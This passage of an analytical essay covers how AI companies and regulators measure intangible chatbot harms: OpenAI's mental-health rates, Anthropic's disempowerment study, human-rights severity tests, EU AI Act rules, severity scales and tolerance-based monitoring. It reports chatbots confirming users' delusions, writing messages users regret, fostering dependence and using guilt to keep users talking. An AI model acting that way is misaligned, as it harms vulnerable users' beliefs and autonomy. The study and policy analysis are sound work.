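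To get these rates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing each kind of conversation, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and used an automated system to flag conversations that matched. The guide to emotional reliance describes users who seem attached to the chatbot at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations, which fits the man with the companion bot. OpenAI gave no separate rate for depression because it reasoned that its work on suicide already covered the most acute cases. The table therefore omits people who are depressed but neither suicidal nor attached to ChatGPT.

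OpenAI warns that small changes in method can greatly change the measured rate of a rare condition. Suppose 500 of every million users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and the system catches 400 of them but wrongly flags 300 other people. The measured rate would be 0.07%, although the true rate is 0.05%. If the system wrongly flagged 1,000 people, which is still only one in a thousand, the measured rate would double to 0.14%.

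The rates also don't show how much of the distress ChatGPT caused. Platformer notes that nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness each year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are ill. Unlike mental illness, emotional attachment to ChatGPT can't occur without using ChatGPT, but some attached users may be no worse off.

### Anthropic's count of conversations

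In *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and another research group measured something closer to a loss of autonomy, which they call disempowerment. It happens when talking to an AI leads people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Transcripts rarely reveal what somebody truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment.

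Researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as coding help, and a stronger one rated the potential for harm in the rest as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe". A conversation had severe potential for false beliefs if, for example, Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot. To protect privacy, the researchers studied summaries of groups of similar conversations.

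According to Anthropic's own account of the study, about 1 in 1,300 conversations showed severe potential for false beliefs. The rate was 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. About 1 in 2,500 conversations showed severe dependence, with users writing things like "I can't get through my day without you".

A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs. The number of people affected could be smaller. If each affected user had four such conversations a day, there would be 19,000 affected users.

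The ratings are also less precise than they look. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so "moderate" and "severe" count as a match. The screening step missed a little over a tenth of the relevant conversations.

Some users seemed to have been harmed. In 0.048% of conversations there were signs that a user had taken on a false belief, and in 0.018% that a user had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures lower bounds, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back and say so.

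Users gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted on scripts Claude wrote or adopted its value judgements, but users who had adopted false beliefs stayed satisfied. A company that relied on complaints would therefore miss most of this harm, and training models on users' ratings might make it worse.

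Moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though only in conversations that users chose to rate. Anthropic can't say why, but its models, its users or their feedback habits may have changed.

### Did the counts affect a release?

OpenAI used its measurements to update GPT-5, and says the update cut unwanted responses by 65–80% across these kinds of conversation. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, an automated grader approved 97% of the new version's responses and 50% of the previous version's. OpenAI built such tests around cases that its models handled badly, so the scores don't measure how often ordinary users get a poor answer. The right answer is also debatable, since clinicians who rated the same responses agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

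OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for its future models, so it now measures these harms before release, which its Preparedness Framework doesn't require. But it gave no score at which a model would fail. The tests also measure only what the chatbot writes, not what happens to the user, who could get kind and sensible replies every time and still be up at four in the morning talking to it.

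Outsiders can run their own tests. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds with tighter restrictions on content about suicide and self-harm (Fortune, 2026). Two months later, after extensive testing, the child safety group Common Sense Media called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes a failure that parents would probably consider serious however rarely it happened. Common Sense Media reached its verdict without pricing anything, but the product was already on the market by then, and an advocacy group can't withdraw it.

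### Scale, scope and remedy

Counting victims doesn't show how badly each one suffered. Human rights lawyers have a test for this that doesn't involve money. The UN's *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) tell companies to judge an impact by how grave it is (its scale), how many people it affects (its scope), and whether anyone can remedy it. A remedy has to put the victims in a position at least equivalent to the one they were in before.

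| | Fake nude | Invented fraud conviction | Dependence on a companion bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Grave, even if everyone knows it is fake | Grave if it costs someone a career | Anything from mild to grave |
| Scope | One person, or thousands if a popular tool allows it | One person at a time, though the same flaw may affect many | Possibly more than a million people |
| Remedy | Poor, because nobody can recall every copy | Partial, because the company can correct the answer but may not find everyone who read it | Often possible, through treatment or changes to the product |

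Under the UN's guidance, an impact can be severe on any one of these grounds, whereas OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a risk to meet all five of its criteria. A fake nude does not meet all five but could easily be severe under the UN's guidance. That guidance also says companies should deal first with the most severe harms and those that would become impossible to remedy if they delayed, so companies can set priorities without putting a price on humiliation.

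The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, built a similar test into HUDERIA, its 2024 method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors study where the system will be used and consult the people it may affect. They then rate each possible impact by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability, and plan how to prevent or reduce it. Consultation could reveal harms that a company wouldn't think of, such as the blame a teacher faced when a parent asked what she had done to provoke a fake nude. HUDERIA is guidance that governments don't have to use.

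Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some organisations to assess a high-risk AI system's impact on fundamental rights before using it. The rule applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain other systems, such as those that score people's credit. They must describe how they will use the system, who could be affected, the specific risks of harm, who will oversee the system, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. A city council would have to do this for software that screens job applicants, but a supermarket chain using the same software generally wouldn't.

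Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, stress that these assessments should cover immaterial harms, including harm to privacy, mental health and equality. They recommend working from specific scenarios. "AI in law enforcement" is too vague to assess, but an assessor can ask which rights facial recognition at a particular kind of event would promote or damage, and which should prevail if they conflict. This is a good way to get dignity listed and described, but it has less effect on the final decision because Article 27 doesn't set a level of harm at which an organisation must give up the system.

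### Why three Level 3 harms are not a Level 9

A severity scale lets assessors compare cases more quickly, but the ratings depend heavily on how its levels are worded. CSET's first coding scheme for the AI Incident Database had five levels, from "negligible" to "critical". An incident could be "moderate" if it injured somebody or materially affected people's finances or civil liberties. A "severe" incident had to kill or gravely injure people, or disrupt society across a region or a country, or come close to doing so. An incident in which a fake nude deeply humiliated a woman could therefore hardly be rated above "moderate" unless she was also badly injured. CSET's later scheme distinguishes tangible harm that occurred from near misses and more distant risks, but for the intangible harms it tracks, it mainly records whether they occurred.

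MIT's AI Incident Tracker avoids part of this problem by rating psychological and physical harm separately, on the same five levels. But an assessor then has several ratings for one incident and may be tempted to add them up.

Severity levels put harms in order but don't show how much worse one level is than the next, so any numbers that rise from level to level fit the scale equally well. Adding levels together can therefore mislead. Suppose a fake nude causes Level 3 harm to a woman's reputation, mental health and dignity. The three levels add up to nine, which would rank the fake nude as worse than a death at Level 5.

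| Numbers given to Levels 1 to 5 | Three harms at Level 3 | One harm at Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 9 | 5 |
| 1, 2, 4, 20, 100 | 12 | 100 |

The fake nude is worse than the death with the first set of numbers, but the death is about eight times as bad with the second. The scale itself provides no basis for choosing between the two sets. Many risk matrices have the same flaw because they multiply a level by a probability.

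Assessors can compare incidents by severity level without adding the levels together. They can use the worst rating, which would leave the fake nude at Level 3. They can call one incident worse than another if it scores at least as high in every category and higher in at least one. Or they can adopt a rule in advance, such as counting Level 3 harm in three categories as Level 4. Such a rule would have helped Gomez and colleagues, whose scale had no way to combine several Level 3 ratings. The rule would still be a moral judgement, but people could argue about it before it affected a real case.

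Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Harmonics* that precise severity scores are often arbitrary, citing evidence that editors of the AI Incident Database often rated the same incident differently. Their method instead combines a ranking of harms by severity with people's annotations of what kind of harm occurred in each reported incident. It then uses a version of the Gini coefficient, which economists usually use to measure income inequality, to calculate how concentrated each kind of harm is in particular parts of the ranking. Political and physical harms were the most concentrated, so Vei and colleagues give them priority. They report that the order of priority changed little when they added errors to the annotations or altered the severity ranking.

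That stability is reassuring, but the method doesn't fully solve the problem of unknown distances between levels. Vei and colleagues checked their metric against an older one, the Criticality Index, and say that a linear formula converts one into the other when both use the same rankings. The Criticality Index averages ranks, which treats the step from Level 1 to Level 2 as equal to the step from Level 4 to Level 5. The results also reflect any bias in which incidents get reported. A better formula won't correct that bias if journalists write about election deepfakes and ignore lonely people with companion bots.

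### Severity before probability

The AI Act defines risk in the usual way, as a harm's probability combined with its severity. It doesn't say how to combine the two, or how to measure either one when the harm is to a fundamental right. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, found no specific method in anything from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment to its recent guidelines.

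Even the probability depends on what an assessor counts as the event. Suppose each conversation with a chatbot has a 1 in 100,000 chance of seriously harming someone's mental health. A company could truthfully call the risk per conversation tiny, but if people have a million conversations with the chatbot in a year, the expected number of harmed users is ten, and the chance that it harms at least one is over 99.99%.

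Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach. The assessor judges how severe a harm would be and estimates its probability only if the severity is above a threshold. The severity scores in the example below are invented.

| | Severity | Probability | Severity × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image tool that could degrade people | 100 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Filter that sometimes loses emails | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

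Multiplication makes the email filter the greater risk. If the assessor had given degradation a score of 1,000, the image tool would have come first, with a result of 1. A severity-first assessor doesn't need either score, only agreement that degrading someone is worse than losing their email and that only the first is serious enough to examine further. The approach therefore suits harms that people can rank but not price. Gasiola and colleagues suggest that court decisions could help with the ranking, because a judge who puts data protection above a company's freedom to do business has in effect ranked the two.

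The Act's text partly supports their reading. It bans some uses of AI, such as live facial recognition by police in public places, regardless of how likely harm is, though with exceptions. It also lists areas, such as hiring, where systems count as high-risk because the possible harm is severe, and lets companies argue afterwards that their system poses no significant risk. But some of the bans mention likelihood, and the exceptions show that a system's purpose matters too. Gasiola and colleagues therefore consider severity and also weigh the harm against the system's benefits and the cost of regulating it.

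Severity-first assessment can miss harms that build up slowly. An assessor who rates messages one at a time would dismiss as minor a companion bot's message asking the user to stay, and would never find out how often the bot sends it. The assessor has to judge the severity of a year of such messages taken together.

Companies will make many of these choices themselves, and Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a company picks whichever method gives its system a lower rating. For example, it could define the event as a single conversation. It could also estimate probability only from harms it has already observed, which would give a probability of zero if it collected no data. They propose requiring estimates under several interpretations, so that a company would have to report the ten expected victims as well as the 1 in 100,000 chance.

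### Watching for a change in the rate

Rules about single incidents don't suit emotional dependence, so Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance-based monitoring. A regulator or company sets a normal rate for a continuing harm, measures the rate regularly and acts when it goes outside an agreed range. Banks already monitor losses from fraud this way.

Suppose 0.15% of a chatbot's weekly users are normally heavily attached to it, and the company's tolerance is 0.18%. If a new version of the model pushes the rate to 0.2%, the company has to investigate and perhaps withdraw the update. It can do this without putting a price on dependence or knowing exactly how much of it the chatbot causes, because a sudden jump after an update is a good reason to suspect the update.

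For this to work, companies first need to agree on what they are counting. OpenAI reports users who show signs of distress, while Anthropic reports conversations that could disempower people. Companies also need to measure continuously, whereas both companies' published figures are snapshots. Finally, somebody has to decide how much harm is tolerable. Gomez and colleagues warn that otherwise each developer will in effect choose its own baseline. The developers also hold most of the data and have the least incentive to report what it shows.

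A better detector could set off a false alarm, because it would find more cases even if users were no worse off. To correct for this, the company could run the old and new detectors on the same conversations and adjust the baseline for the difference. An outsider would need to check the adjustment, since the company could also easily use it to hide a real increase.

The more fundamental objection is that tolerance-based monitoring treats as normal any harm that exists when it begins. At 900 million users, a normal rate of 0.15% means that 1.35 million heavily attached people trigger no alarm. A fixed rate also allows more people to be harmed as a product grows. When ChatGPT went from 800 million to 900 million weekly users, the same rate would have added 150,000 heavily attached people without an alarm. If the company resets the baseline every year, a 10% annual rise would never exceed a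 20% tolerance, although the rate would nearly double in seven years.

Regulators could reduce these problems by keeping the original baseline, limiting the number of people affected as well as the rate, and lowering the tolerance over time. They could also set a limit that doesn't depend on how much harm is normal. Gomez and colleagues cite the Bank of England, which requires firms to set the point at which a disruption to their services becomes intolerable. For dependence, a regulator would have to ask what rate people would accept if they understood the harm, and that rate could be far below today's.

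### Limits that no benefit can outweigh

An absolute limit forbids something whatever its benefits, so it accepts no starting level of harm. One example is Britain's ban on making sexual deepfakes of adults without their consent. A man who makes one can't defend himself by showing that other people's enjoyment of it outweighed the woman's suffering. Gasiola and colleagues describe a similar idea in European law, where damage to the core of a fundamental right always outweighs the purpose of the system that causes it.

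Sixteen technology companies accepted part of this idea at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, when they promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) think such thresholds should cover more than weapons and cyberattacks. An earlier draft dealt only with dangerous capabilities and malicious use. After consulting outside experts, they added large-scale discrimination and other social harms, and their final list includes non-consensual intimate images. They recommend adding written assessments of impact to any numerical estimates and leaving a margin of safety where the evidence is uncertain. They deliberately leave the exact limits to governments and companies.

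Those limits are hard to draw because hardly any safeguard is perfect. If a single fake nude were intolerable, nobody could offer an image generator that edits photographs of people, since some user would eventually get around its filters. A limit on what a company does is much easier to apply than a limit on the harm that results. For example, a law could forbid companies to offer a tool for undressing people in photographs, or to release an image generator without testing whether it will undress them. A company could then comply fully even if a few users got past its filters.

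A rule can require a company to correct a false statement about a person after the victim reports it, even though no chatbot can avoid every such statement. Similarly, a rule could ban bots from using guilt to stop people leaving, and a tester could check for this behavior before release. That is more realistic than banning emotional attachment, which would be absurd because some people benefit from it and others would become attached to almost anything that talked to them.

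Limits of this kind still allow some harm, and monitoring is most useful for catching what remains. A company that had never offered an undressing tool would still have to count the fake nudes its users managed to make, and act if the number rose. Even firm bans tend to acquire exceptions. The AI Act forbids employers to use AI that infers workers' emotions, but allows it for medical or safety reasons, so a company that wants to monitor its drivers' faces has a reason to call the system a fatigue detector.
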